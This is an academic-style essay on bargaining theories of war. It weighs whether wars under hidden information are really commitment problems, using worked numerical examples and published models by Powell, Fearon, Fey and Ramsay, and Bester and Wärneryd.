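In this model, the only punishment for a surprise attack is a long war. In the first five periods, there is so much to win that even the certainty of a fight to the finish would not deter an attack. From the sixth period on, that certainty would deter one, but neither side believes the other would fight to the finish, because both know they will want to settle in the thirteenth. They therefore expect only a short war, which isn't enough to deter an attack. If they somehow fail to settle in the thirteenth period, they have to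 fight on until the twentieth.

By the time they settle, they have together spent 24 on a prize worth 12. If they split the prize evenly, each is left with 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start. The model is a good reason to doubt that such escalation is a sign of irrationality, though many analysts treat it as one.

The missing commitment here is partly a threat. From the sixth period on, the sides could have peace if they could bind themselves to punish an attack by fighting to the finish. In the first five periods, peace would require a binding promise not to attack.

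I would not read this as a refutation of Powell's condition, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev adapt for their own model.

Powell measures power by what a side can expect to get from fighting, so the same battlefield advantage can be a large shift in power in one period and a small one in another. Their objection does count against inferring the risk of war directly from troop numbers or the odds of winning a battle.

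The example also does not explain negotiated endings as well as it might. With an 18% chance of collapse in each battle, both sides survive all 12 battles only about 9% of the time. More than nine in ten of these wars would therefore end in the destruction of one side, but most of the wars in their historical count did not. Other numbers could match better, and these are meant only as an illustration.

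### Three cases at the edge

The power-shift mechanism does not cover everything that people have called a commitment problem. In a 2006 draft of *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev list three causes of war under complete information that fall outside it, including the cost of arming and coordination failures. Quarrels between domestic factions are another case.

Two sides can both prefer war when deterrence costs more than fighting, even if power isn't shifting. Suppose two equal sides split the income evenly, but each spends 0.125 of it in every period on forces to deter the other, which leaves each with 0.375 to consume. A war would destroy a fifth of the income, but the winner would no longer need an army. Each side has an even chance of winning, so it expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a period from fighting. If they are patient enough to ignore the losses during the war, both prefer to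 fight. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorial government.

Powell calls this a different type of commitment problem. That seems right, because both sides would do better still if they could disarm and keep 0.5 each, but neither can trust the other not to rearm and attack. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, presents costly peace as a new explanation for war and uses the costs of arming to explain the Iraq War. Coe stresses that some wars leave both sides better off than peace would have. This is true in the example if peace means the armed peace they actually have. But Coe also traces the costs of peace back to commitment problems and hidden information, so the disagreement with Powell is mostly about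 whether to call those costs or the problems behind them the cause of war.

The first-strike example can show how coordination failure differs from a commitment problem. We assume that if both sides attack at once, each wins with probability 0.5.

| What a side expects if | First striker wins 60% | First striker wins 65% |
|---|---|---|
| both hold back | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| it attacks and the other holds back | 0.48 | 0.52 |
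| it holds back and the other attacks | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| both attack | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When the first striker wins 65% of the time, attacking is better whatever the other side does, so both attack. When the first striker wins 60% of the time, each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to attack if it expects an attack, so peace and war are both equilibria. If they fight in the 60% case, they do so out of mistrust, since each would have kept to a peaceful deal if it had trusted the other to do the same.

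Powell's definition excludes such cases. In the handbook chapter, a commitment problem exists only when every equilibrium is inefficient, and if some equilibria are efficient, the problem might instead be called a coordination failure. Leventoğlu and Slantchev also treat coordination failure as separate from a commitment problem, as does Fearon, who suggested coordination to Powell as a cause of war. A binding commitment would still help here, because if one side bound itself not to attack, the other would have no reason to attack. But even if a commitment would prevent war, that doesn't prove that the lack of one caused it, and reassurance alone might also work.

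**Domestic factions.** A government may go to war because victory would help it stay in office. Suppose its country would win with probability 0.6 and war would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. The faction in office keeps nine tenths of what the country gets, and the other faction gets the rest. The government has a 50% chance of staying in office under peace and a 90% chance after winning a war. It can then expect 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.39 from fighting. Under peace, the government can expect only half of its country's share, so it would need that share to be about 0.79 to accept a settlement. The other country will give up at most 0.68.

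If the first country were a single actor, it would accept anything above 0.48, and there would be no war. Powell classes this as a commitment problem between the factions. The opposition would gain by promising the government a large enough payment to keep the peace, but once in office it would have no reason to pay. He notes that his condition fits only roughly because the case has more than two players. The later chapter also lists agency problems, in which leaders and the people they act for have different interests, as a separate source of war. Fearon had excluded conflicts inside a state from his puzzle at the outset.

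Whatever we call this problem, the missing promise is domestic. No fixed division of the territory would satisfy both governments, even if the two countries could firmly commit to it.

### A catch-all label

If a commitment problem can involve a growing army, a surprise attack, a mountain pass, an arms bill or an election, the term may be too broad to explain anything. Powell raised this objection himself in 2006, writing that the idea is "largely serving as a catch-all label" if different wars have in common only that the parties could not bind themselves. He defended the idea by arguing that a few mechanisms might account for many wars, and his main evidence was the inefficiency condition.

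In the handbook chapter, Powell defines a commitment problem at its most basic as a game in which some other outcome would be better for the players than any equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is the classic case, and the right-hand column of the table above shows one. Powell considers this definition too broad to guide research.

If an outcome that everyone would prefer is not an equilibrium, then by definition at least one player would gain by departing from it. So whenever all the equilibria of a game are wasteful, we can say that the players "could not commit" to something better, but saying so only restates the inefficiency puzzle.

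Powell's solution was to sort commitment problems into narrower types. Suppose a ruling party can spend 0.1 now to raise next year's income from 1 to 1.3, but whoever is in office next year will take all of that income.

- If the party has a 30% chance of staying in office, its expected gain is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so it doesn't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.
- If it has a 50% chance, the expected gain is 0.15 and it invests. But if investing would itself cut that chance to 40%, the party would expect 0.4 × 1.3 − 0.1 = 0.42 from investing and 0.5 from doing nothing. This is the power-shift problem again, without any fighting.
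- A party may also waste money now to change what its successor will want to do, for example by running up debt so that the next government spends less. Powell calls this a soft-power commitment problem.

All three are wasteful and involve an inability to commit, but they have different causes and remedies. A longer term in office would help with the first but might do nothing about the third.

A narrow definition of a commitment problem must therefore require more than waste. Fearon's original wording already did, describing states "unable credibly to commit to uphold a mutually preferable bargain". This implies a particular bargain and a party that would not uphold it. On this definition, anyone who blames a war on a commitment problem should be able to name the deal, the party that would break it, and what that party would gain. In the preventive war, the deal is 0.34 a period, and the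 rising side would break it because it could get at least 0.56. In the lottery, the loser of the draw would break the deal. Costly deterrence also qualifies, and so does the war between factions, provided we keep track of who would be making the promise to whom. Coordination failure does not qualify, because nobody would break the peaceful deal.

The choice of definition matters most for hidden information. Side 1's gamble on an unknown cost of fighting wastes 0.06 of the good on average. Under the broad definition, that waste is nearly enough to make the gamble a commitment problem. To call it one under the narrow definition, we would still have to identify the promise that would have been broken.

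## The argument that hidden information is also a commitment problem

According to the full unification thesis, every war between rational parties comes from an inability to commit. This includes the war that side 1 risks when it bargains without knowing side 2's cost of fighting. The promise that the parties can't credibly make could be to tell the truth, not to exploit what the other side reveals, or to keep to a settlement agreed before anyone knew who was strong.

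### Who holds this view

The standard works on the theory do not state this argument. Fearon comes close when he writes of hidden information that the cause of war must be "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". In his account, a temptation to mislead prevents disclosure, much as a temptation to renege prevents other deals. But he treats hidden information and commitment problems as separate, and where hidden motives make a commitment problem worse, he calls this an interaction between them.

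In their survey *The Reasons for Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2009) list five reasons why bargaining fails and call commitment problems "probably the single most pervasive reason". They follow Powell in tracing indivisibility back to commitment, and suggest that a leader's bias towards war might also reflect "some sort of commitment problem". They do not extend this to hidden information, which they list first, as a separate reason. In his course text *Rationalist Theories of War*, Slantchev (2014) also lists uncertainty about the bargaining range separately from commitment problems.

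Baliga and Sjöström (2013), in *Bargaining and War*, say there is no commitment problem in one model of war with hidden information. In the model, a rich country, South, decides how much to pay a poor country, North, to keep the peace. North is either tough or weak. South sometimes refuses to pay because North may be bluffing, and if North is tough, there is a war. Baliga and Sjöström see no commitment problem because the game ends once South pays or North attacks, so North can never return to ask for more. But a promise not to ask for more is only one of the promises that North might be unable to make.

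Leventoğlu and Slantchev write something that sounds like the unification thesis: avoiding a bargaining failure generally requires one or both actors to commit to certain courses of action. But they are introducing commitment as the second of two major accounts of war, after hidden information. The thesis is therefore best treated as an argument that the theory permits, not as a position any of these authors holds.

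### Promising to tell the truth

Suppose side 2 could bind itself to report its cost of fighting truthfully. Side 1 would demand 0.8 from the high-cost type and 0.6 from the low-cost type, and both would accept. Side 1 would then expect 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74, compared with 0.68 from the gamble. The high-cost type would still get 0.2 and the low-cost type 0.4, but side 1 could give up a little of its gain to make the promise worthwhile for side 2.

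This fits the narrow definition of a commitment problem because we can name the deal and the party that would break it. The high-cost type would lie to keep 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Reputation can sometimes enforce honesty. Fearon noted that even announcements that require no sacrifice may matter if the parties meet often enough in similar disputes to build reputations. If a state lies in one dispute, others might not believe it in the next.

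A penalty can enforce a promise of honesty only if someone discovers the lie. If an inspector could measure side 2's cost during the crisis, side 2 could have the inspector confirm it, and the promise would add little. The promise would matter more if the truth came out later, while a penalty could still hurt side 2. Side 2's main problem is that it can't prove its cost, and calling that a commitment problem does little more than rename it.

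### Promising not to exploit a secret

Sometimes a party could prove what it knows but doesn't dare to. Suppose side 2 has a secret plan that gives it a 60% chance of winning, or only 40% if side 1 learns of the plan in time to prepare. The prize is worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. If side 1 could see the plan without preparing for it, both sides would prefer any share for side 2 between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. But once side 1 has prepared, side 2 expects only 0.3 from war and may have to accept a share that small. So side 2 keeps the plan secret, and side 1 continues to underestimate side 2's chance of winning.

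Japan had the same reason for secrecy before it attacked Russia in 1904. The side that learns the secret cannot credibly promise not to use it to prepare. In the example, side 1 would break that promise because preparing raises its expected payoff from war from 0.3 to 0.5.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) comes closer than any other published work to stating the unification thesis. It argues that any coordination that depends on sharing private information faces "a fundamental commitment problem", because no party can credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. One of its examples is an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and once it has read the names it has no reason to pay.

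Schlegel and Sun's solution is to commit to forgetting. They imagine a pill that lets the buyer inspect the list and then erases it from memory if there is no sale. People can't do this, but an AI system might examine a secret inside sealed hardware that deletes it afterwards.

This argument applies better to plans and weapons than to the cost of fighting. Knowing side 2's cost wouldn't help side 1 win a war, but it would help side 1 decide how much to demand. The high-cost type could safely reveal its cost only if side 1 promised to demand no more from it than from the low-cost type. Side 1 would then demand 0.6 from both, so the information would be of no use to it. It would also expect less than the 0.68 it gets by gambling, so it would want something in return. If the two sides had agreed on terms before side 2 learned its cost, neither would have needed to ask about it.

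### A split agreed before anyone knows

The strongest argument for unification relies on early commitment, meaning commitment before the parties learn their types (the *ex ante* stage, in economics). Suppose two sides dispute a good worth 1. Each is equally likely to turn out strong or weak, independently of the other, and will learn only its own type. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and two sides of the same type are equally likely to win. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

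Before learning its type, each side has an even chance of winning a war, so it expects 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 from fighting. A binding even split gives it 0.5, so both sides would agree to that split, or to any other fixed division that gives each more than 0.45.

A side that then learns it is strong still doesn't know its opponent's strength. The opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong, so the strong side's chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, and its expected payoff from war is 0.60 after the cost of fighting. A weak side wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35 and has an expected payoff of 0.30.

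| What a side knows about itself | War | Half-and-half split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| It is weak | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| It is strong | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The strong side now wants to leave the agreement because it expects to gain 0.10 by fighting. In this view, its strength explains why it wants to leave, but war happens because it is free to leave. If neither side could leave, they would stay at peace without learning each other's strength.

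The structure resembles Powell's lottery, except that the draw here determines who is strong, and the winner breaks the deal instead of the loser.

Jackson and Morelli use a similar example to show how hidden information causes war. Country A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and beats country B with probability 3/4 if strong and 1/4 if weak. A settlement that is certain to avoid war must give a strong A at least 3/4 minus its cost of war. B can't tell whether A is strong, so a weak A can claim the same share, which leaves B with at most 1/4 plus that cost. If war costs each country less than 1/8, B would rather fight.

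Jackson and Morelli's example begins when A already knows its strength. Before that, each country would have expected 1/2 minus its cost from war, and both would have preferred an even split. A supporter of unification can therefore accept all their reasoning and still say that the war comes from a missing commitment.

By the same argument, a promise of fixed shares would have prevented side 1's gamble. Before side 2 learns its cost, side 1 expects 0.68 from the coming negotiation and side 2 expects 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26. Any fixed share for side 1 between 0.68 and 0.74 would leave both better off, and this range is as wide as the 0.06 that the gamble wastes. Suppose they agree on 0.7 for side 1 and 0.3 for side 2. If side 2 then learns that its cost is low, it will want to break the agreement, because it can get 0.4 by fighting.

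### Why early deals can be efficient

This argument is based on the Coase theorem. As Baliga and Sjöström state it, rational parties who can bargain freely and pay each other without restriction will agree on whatever produces the largest total benefit. The theorem requires complete information, which is why hidden information can lead to war. But before the parties learn their types, neither knows anything the other doesn't, so they can bargain as though they had complete information. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, North learns its type before anything else happens. The unification argument adds an earlier stage, in which North and South can sign a binding agreement.

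Peace gives the sides more in total than war, whatever their types turn out to be, so an efficient rule is easy to find: a fixed split that ignores types. In other disputes, the best outcome depends on what the parties will learn, but a well-designed early contract can still achieve it.

Suppose a seller values a painting at 40, and a buyer will soon learn whether it is worth 20, 60 or 100 to them, with equal probability. If they wait until then to trade, the seller does best to ask for 100, for an expected gain of 20. But at that price they miss a worthwhile sale if the buyer's value is 60. The buyer could instead pay now for the right to buy the painting later at 40. That right is worth (20 + 60) / 3, or about 26.7, to the buyer, so both gain if the fee is between 20 and 26.7. The buyer will then buy the painting exactly when it is worth more to them than to the seller, without telling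 anyone its value. But the contract must bind the seller, who would otherwise ask for more than 40 once the buyer wanted the painting.

A famous result in economics does not rule this out, although it may seem to. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each have hidden information, and Baliga and Sjöström report that the two may be unable to reach an efficient outcome "even under full commitment". Myerson and Satterthwaite assume, however, that each party already knows its own value and may still refuse to trade. Their result therefore concerns late commitment, when each party knows its own value but not the other's, and does not apply to parties who gave up the right to refuse before learning their own values.

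### Timing, beliefs and enforcement

The early-commitment argument requires a time when the parties could have made a deal but did not yet know their types. States often have no such time. Japan, for example, had spent a decade reforming its army by 1904, so a deal made before anyone knew the results would have had to come much earlier. Two states could more easily make such a deal now about how to divide something whose military value depends on technology that neither has developed.

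The two sides don't have to be completely ignorant of their strength. In the strong/weak example, suppose one side learns that it will be strong with probability q, while its opponent is still equally likely to be either type. The first side expects 0.60q + 0.30(1 − q) from war, which is less than 0.5 as long as q is below two thirds. If it is 60% sure of its strength, it would still sign an agreement that gives it half. At 70% it would refuse half but accept a somewhat larger share.

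The unification thesis is much weaker if the parties never had a suitable time to agree. One can still argue that they would have stayed at peace had they bound themselves earlier. But they had no chance to make a deal, so there was none to break. Under the narrow definition, this is hardly a commitment problem, even if a later commitment might still help.

The argument also assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about who is likely to be strong. If each were 70% sure that it would be the strong one and still thought its opponent equally likely to be either type, each would expect 0.51 from war, and no fixed split could satisfy both. Fearon rules this out by requiring that rational parties with the same evidence reach the same estimate, but he suspects that limits on people's reasoning may explain such disagreements better than hidden information does. An early treaty would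 not help two governments that were both overconfident when they negotiated it.

Enforcing the split would be simpler than enforcing honesty, because the enforcer only has to see whether a side attacks. In the strong/weak example, a bond worth a little over 0.10 would stop a strong side that doesn't know its opponent's type. If the strong side found out that its opponent was weak, it would expect 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 from war, and the bond would have to be worth more than 0.25.

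As with Powell's lottery, states would need an outside party to enforce the penalty. Jackson and Morelli point out that an international body such as the United Nations can do this only if its members have their own reasons to enforce the agreement. Those members may have to enforce it against a country that has just discovered it is stronger than they thought.

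## The argument that hidden information is a separate cause

An early treaty can keep two sides at peace, whether they turn out strong or weak, because it binds them before either knows its own strength. Parties to a crisis usually negotiate after each has learned its own strength. If hidden information is only a commitment problem, a sufficiently binding promise should still prevent war at that stage. But when war would cause only small losses and strength is hidden, no promise that both sides would willingly make can guarantee peace, whatever procedure they use to negotiate it.

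### Checking every procedure at once

In the earlier example of an unknown cost of fighting, side 1 made a single demand, and side 2 had to accept it or fight. A critic could blame the war on that rule. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that a crisis, unlike an election, has no fixed rules. Nobody settles in advance who may make proposals, whether a state can attack after the other side accepts its offer, or where a mediator would fit in. Small changes to such rules have overturned well-known results. To prove that hidden information itself makes war unavoidable, one would have to show that no possible procedure could prevent it.

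Mechanism design, a branch of economics, makes this possible. Economists use it to work out which outcomes are possible under any set of rules, whereas in ordinary game theory they start with particular rules and predict the outcome. Its main tool is the revelation principle, under which a very simple procedure can reproduce any equilibrium of any procedure, however complicated.

In the simple procedure, a go-between privately asks each side for its type, then carries out the outcome that sides of the reported types would have produced in the original negotiation. Neither side can gain by lying. If a weak side could gain by claiming to be strong, it could also have gained in the original negotiation by acting as a strong side would, so its original behaviour would not have been part of an equilibrium.

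Economists call a procedure incentive compatible if each side does best by reporting its type honestly when it expects the other to do the same. If no such procedure can guarantee peace, no other procedure can either.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate the principle with a small crisis. Country 1 challenges country 2, which can give in or resist. If country 2 resists, country 1 can back down or fight. Each country's cost of fighting is either low or so high that it would rather give up the prize than risk a war. In one equilibrium, both types of country 1 make the challenge, but only the low-cost types stand firm after that. The go-between could replace the whole crisis with this table:

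| | Country 2 reports a low cost | Country 2 reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 reports a low cost | War | Country 2 gives in |
| Country 1 reports a high cost | Country 1 backs down | Country 2 gives in |

If country 1 has a high cost, it gains nothing by reporting a low one. The lie changes the outcome only when country 2 has a low cost, and then it causes a war that country 1 wanted to avoid.

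Fey and Ramsay also require agreements to be voluntary, so each side can refuse a settlement if it expects more from war. In their model, a side may refuse at any stage, even after it has seen the final terms and worked out what they imply about its opponent. No court can enforce a contract between states, so the model drops economists' usual assumption that parties can't back out of a contract once they have agreed to it.

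### Why a weak side would pose as strong

Suppose each side in the strong/weak example has learned its own type. If each could also see the other's type, they could always make a deal. Two equal sides could split the good evenly, and a strong side could take 0.8 and leave the rest to a weak one. Either way, each side would get 0.05 more than it could expect from war.

Now suppose a go-between offers the same terms based on what the sides report. A weak side that tells the truth gets 0.5 against a weak opponent and 0.2 against a strong one, or 0.35 on average. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.8 and 0.5, or 0.65 on average. The weak side therefore lies, because the procedure never leads to a war that would test its claim.

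Better terms can't solve this problem. If a procedure never leads to war, a side's share can depend only on what it reports or does, not on its actual strength. If one type expected a larger share than the other, the other would imitate it, so both types must expect the same share.

The strong type of each side expects 0.60 from war and won't agree to less. The weak type of each side must then expect at least 0.60 from an agreement as well. Together the two sides would need to expect at least 1.20 from a good worth 1. No procedure can give them that, whether it uses arbitration, secret messages or many rounds of offers.

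Late commitment doesn't help, because a strong side won't sign a contract that gives it less than 0.60 on average, however firmly the contract would bind both sides.

Peace becomes possible if war is more expensive:

| Cost of war to each side | A strong side expects from war | Two sides must expect in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

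If war costs each side at least 0.15, both types of each side will accept an even split. At lower costs, any procedure carries some risk of war.

The strong sides are acting rationally, since 0.60 is the correct average against an unknown opponent. When two strong sides meet, each gets only 0.45 from fighting and would have done better with an even split, but neither knows that its opponent is strong.

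### Hidden costs and hidden strength

Fey and Ramsay prove this for any number of types, provided that the sides' types are independent and both sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is. Let P₁ be side 1's chance of winning as its own strongest type estimates it, and let P₂ be side 1's chance of winning as the strongest type of side 2 estimates it. When costs are known and strength is hidden, no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace if

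c₁ + c₂ < P₁ − P₂

In the strong/weak example, P₁ is 0.65 and P₂ is 0.35, so the two costs must add up to at least 0.30, but they add up to only 0.10.

If the costs of war are high enough, some bargaining procedure guarantees peace, but others may still lead to war. In a 2003 model by William Reed, side 1 makes a single offer, and only side 2 knows side 1's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b. Fey and Ramsay show that a peaceful procedure exists if the two sides' costs add up to at least half of b − a. Reed's single-offer procedure is peaceful only if they add up to at least b − a.

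Hidden costs are much less of an obstacle. If both sides know the odds of winning, an arbitrator can offer each side a share equal to its chance of winning. Every type accepts, because it gets what it would expect from war without the costs of fighting. This works because the two sides' chances add up to 1. When strength is hidden, two strong sides each put their own chance at 0.65, and those estimates add up to 1.30.

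The war in the earlier example of an unknown cost was therefore avoidable. An even split would have given both sides more than they expected from war, which was 0.4 for side 1 and either 0.2 or 0.4 for side 2, depending on its cost. But side 1 would not choose an even split if it could make a demand instead. The demand was a gamble worth 0.68 to side 1, while a settlement that both types of side 2 accept can give it at most 0.6. The high-cost type of side 2 would pay side 1 to give up the gamble, but offering to pay would reveal its high cost.

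Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that institutions "do not just arrive from nowhere" and suggest treating the choice of procedure as part of a larger bargaining game. Their result for hidden costs shows that a peaceful procedure exists, but not that the parties would adopt it.

Guaranteed peace also means that states with high and low costs of fighting must expect the same share, so a state with lower costs can do better only if there is some risk of war. More generally, when costs are hidden, under any bargaining procedure a state with lower costs faces at least as great a risk of war and expects at least as high a payoff as a state with higher costs.

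That pattern may depend on assuming that every dispute ends in either war or peace. Kenkel and Schram (2023), in *Uncertainty in Crisis Bargaining with Multiple Policy Options*, add intermediate options such as sanctions, cyberattacks and support for rebels. They find that, with these options available, a state that privately expects more from war may be less likely to fight, or may get a worse settlement.

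An outsider can also make peace possible by paying a subsidy of at least P₁ − P₂ − (c₁ + c₂), which is 0.20 in the strong/weak example. The two sides then have 1.20 to divide under peace, so each can have 0.60 whatever its type. If the disputed territory were worth $10 billion, the outsider would have to add $2 billion. Fey and Ramsay see this as support for the argument that a dominant power makes the world more peaceful if it is willing to pay. But when the costs of war are low, the subsidy can come close to the value of the whole prize.

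### A binding contract signed too late

States in this model can back out at any stage, so war might occur only because nobody can enforce the settlement. In Bester and Wärneryd's *Conflict and the Social Contract* (2006), the settlement can be enforced. A third party, which they compare to Hobbes's sovereign, offers a contract that binds the two sides once both accept it. Each side knows its own strength when it decides, and if either refuses, they fight. The model also covers lawsuits, where the sides fight in court.

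Bester and Wärneryd find that even a binding contract can't guarantee peace if war destroys too little. In their model, war destroys a fraction of the prize instead of costing each side a fixed amount. With two types, a peaceful contract exists only if the fraction that survives a war is no more than

1 / [1 + λ(2p − 1)]

where λ is the probability that a side is weak and p is a strong side's chance of beating a weak one. With λ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, this is 0.77, so war must destroy at least 23% of the prize. A strong side wins 65% of the time on average, so its expected loss is then 0.65 × 0.23 = 0.15, the same as the threshold in the version with fixed costs.

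They also work out which contract makes war least likely when none can prevent it. The same calculation for the strong/weak example, with the original cost of 0.05 each, gives this contract:

| Pair | How often they meet | Chance of war | Terms if they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weak sides | 25% | 0% | 0.5 each |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 75% | 0.75 to the strong side |
| Two strong sides | 25% | 100% | – |

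Overall, the chance of war is 62.5%. The contract requires the parties to fight in some cases because the risk of war deters weak sides from posing as strong. Under these terms, a weak side expects about 0.34 whether it tells the truth or poses as strong, and a strong side expects exactly the 0.60 it needs to sign. With less war, either weak sides would lie or strong sides would refuse the contract.

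An early contract for an even split would have eliminated the chance of war. The enforcer is equally powerful in both cases, which differ only in when the contract is signed.

War is harder to prevent when it causes smaller losses. Bester and Wärneryd show that as the losses from war approach zero, the chance of war under any contract approaches at least the probability that the sides are not both of the weakest type, which is 75% here. If strength varies continuously, the chance of war approaches 100%.

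Peace is also easier when both sides are more likely to be strong. Suppose each side in the strong/weak example were strong with probability 5/6. A strong side would usually face an equal, so it would expect only 0.5 from war and would accept an even split. Bester and Wärneryd connect this to the Roman writer Vegetius, who advised those who want peace to prepare for war.

Both models of war build on Myerson and Satterthwaite's *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). The paper proves that if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible valuations overlap, no procedure that both would willingly enter can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

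Suppose both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The procedure with the largest average gains then leads to a sale only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. To make every worthwhile sale happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6, which is as much as those sales are worth on average.

This result depends on assumptions about how people value money and risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that a buyer and seller can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A strong side that disliked risk enough would likewise accept an even split rather than gamble on war.

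In one respect, the result about war is more surprising than the result about trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result depends on there being cases in which the seller values the object more than the buyer does. If the buyer and seller both knew that a sale was always worthwhile, a fixed price could guarantee one. The two sides in a war always know that some settlement would be better for both, but they still can't guarantee one, because each side's strength affects what its opponent can expect from fighting. In trade, the buyer's valuation doesn't change what the object is worth to the seller.

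### Whether the commitment only came too late

Someone who thinks that hidden information is a commitment problem can accept all these proofs. Fey and Ramsay require voluntary agreements because a state can use force at any time, and "there is no way a country can commit to not do so". Their theorem therefore assumes that states cannot commit. Bester and Wärneryd allow binding contracts, but a strong side can still refuse to sign. If it had given up the right to refuse before it learned its strength, an even split would have kept the peace.

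This reply has some support in economics. Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who designed incentive-compatible procedures that always reach an efficient outcome without a subsidy. But someone who already knows their own preferences may expect to lose by taking part. On this view, the impossibility results show only that the parties committed too late, after learning their own preferences.

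The reply is that real parties already know their types when they meet. A government usually knows the state of its army before a dispute begins. Bester and Wärneryd's model likewise starts after both sides have invested in arms. A strong side that refuses to sign a contract is not breaking a promise, because it never made one. The only deal it could have broken is an earlier treaty that the parties may never have had a chance to sign, so the war hardly fits the narrow definition of a commitment problem.

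Once the crisis has begun, the obstacle to peace is missing information. Even if the sides gained a perfect way to bind themselves, the chance of war would still be at least 62.5%. But if they could see each other's strength, they could settle every time without any new way to bind themselves. Neither side would want to break the settlement, because each would be getting more than it could expect from war. This assumes that seeing an opponent's forces doesn't make them easier to defeat, as discovering a secret plan of attack would.

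Before the sides learned their types, a binding promise would have been enough to prevent the war. The same war can therefore have two remedies, available at different times. But the claim that every such war is a commitment problem holds only if the sides had a chance to make that promise. For most disputes between states, this objection seems stronger. The commitment argument has more force when the parties can foresee a dispute before they know how strong they will be.

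### The opposite reduction

Some scholars have instead tried to trace all war to hidden information. Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, describes it as conventional wisdom that open conflict can only come from asymmetric information about relative power. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, defends a version of this view and compares war to poker. If all the players could see each other's cards, those sure to lose would not bet, and there would be no real game. Similarly, states that knew each other's strength and resolve could settle without fighting.

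Gartzke argues that apparent commitment problems either reduce to uncertainty or rarely cause war. If two states fight because of a commitment problem and later agree to peace, the settlement must have solved the problem. If they had foreseen that settlement, they could have agreed to something similar before the last stage of fighting and avoided that stage. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage. On this argument, only uncertainty about the future could have stopped them from settling at the start.

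If no settlement could solve the problem, the states would have to fight until one could not continue. Gartzke expects the prospect of such a destructive war to deter them in all but extreme cases.

Leventoğlu and Slantchev give the best answer to the first part of this argument. In their model of repeated battles, which includes no hidden information, both sides foresee the settlement that will end their war, but it would not hold until fighting has reduced what a side could gain from a surprise attack. They therefore cannot avoid the war by agreeing to that settlement at the start.

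Whether the argument about deterrence holds depends on the numbers. In the earlier example of preventive war, both sides knew that the fighting would be decisive and destructive, and the declining side still did better by attacking. Gartzke suggests that someone could pay the vulnerable side in advance, but a lender, like the foreign bank in that example, would have to trust the rising side to repay. Gartzke also claims that such wars are relatively rare, but describes this as something "I simply assert".

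*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected a mistake in the original article's proof. The proof concerned how well researchers can predict war when information is incomplete, so the correction doesn't affect the argument about commitment problems. That argument fails because war can occur without uncertainty, as the model of repeated battles and the preventive-war example both show.

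## Models and experiments that vary commitment and information separately

If hidden information were only a commitment problem, giving the parties more power to bind themselves should prevent some of the wars it causes, and taking that power away should cause more. Theorists can test this by changing one feature of a model and holding the rest fixed, and experimenters can do the same with people in a laboratory. Most theoretical work concerns one kind of commitment, the promise to honour a settlement. In these models, making that promise binding does little to prevent wars that start from hidden information.

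### Offers that side 1 can take back

In the example where side 1 doesn't know side 2's cost of fighting, side 1 demands 0.8. The high-cost type of side 2 accepts and the low-cost type fights. This assumes that side 1 keeps its word after side 2 accepts. In a real crisis nobody would enforce the agreement, and side 2 would reveal its high cost by accepting, so side 1 could then demand more. Pericles warned the Athenians that giving in to Sparta would only lead to a greater demand.

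Fey and colleagues changed the rules so that side 1 could take back an accepted offer and, after some delay, make a second and final demand. As long as delay reduces payoffs at all, the sides act as they do when offers are binding. Side 1 demands 0.8 and sticks to it, and the risk of war is still 30%.

Side 1 had already demanded 0.8, the most the high-cost type would give up, so learning that it faces this type gives it no reason to change its demand. If it asked for more, side 2 would fight, and side 1 would get 0.4 at best.

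A more generous offer would be harder to trust. If side 1 demanded only 0.6 and both types accepted, side 1 would learn nothing about which type it faces. It could then take the offer back and gamble by demanding 0.8, which is worth 0.68 to it. It would do so if it valued a payoff next period at more than about 0.88 times the same payoff now, so a patient side 1 can't credibly offer 0.6 unless something binds it. But even when offers bind and demanding 0.6 would guarantee peace, side 1 still demands 0.8, so the war happens because it prefers the gamble, whether or not it can bind itself to a settlement.

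If the sides lose nothing at all by delaying, however, there are also equilibria in which both types are certain to fight. Side 1 can't tempt the high-cost type by demanding slightly less, such as 0.78, because both know that Side 1 would take the offer back and demand 0.8.

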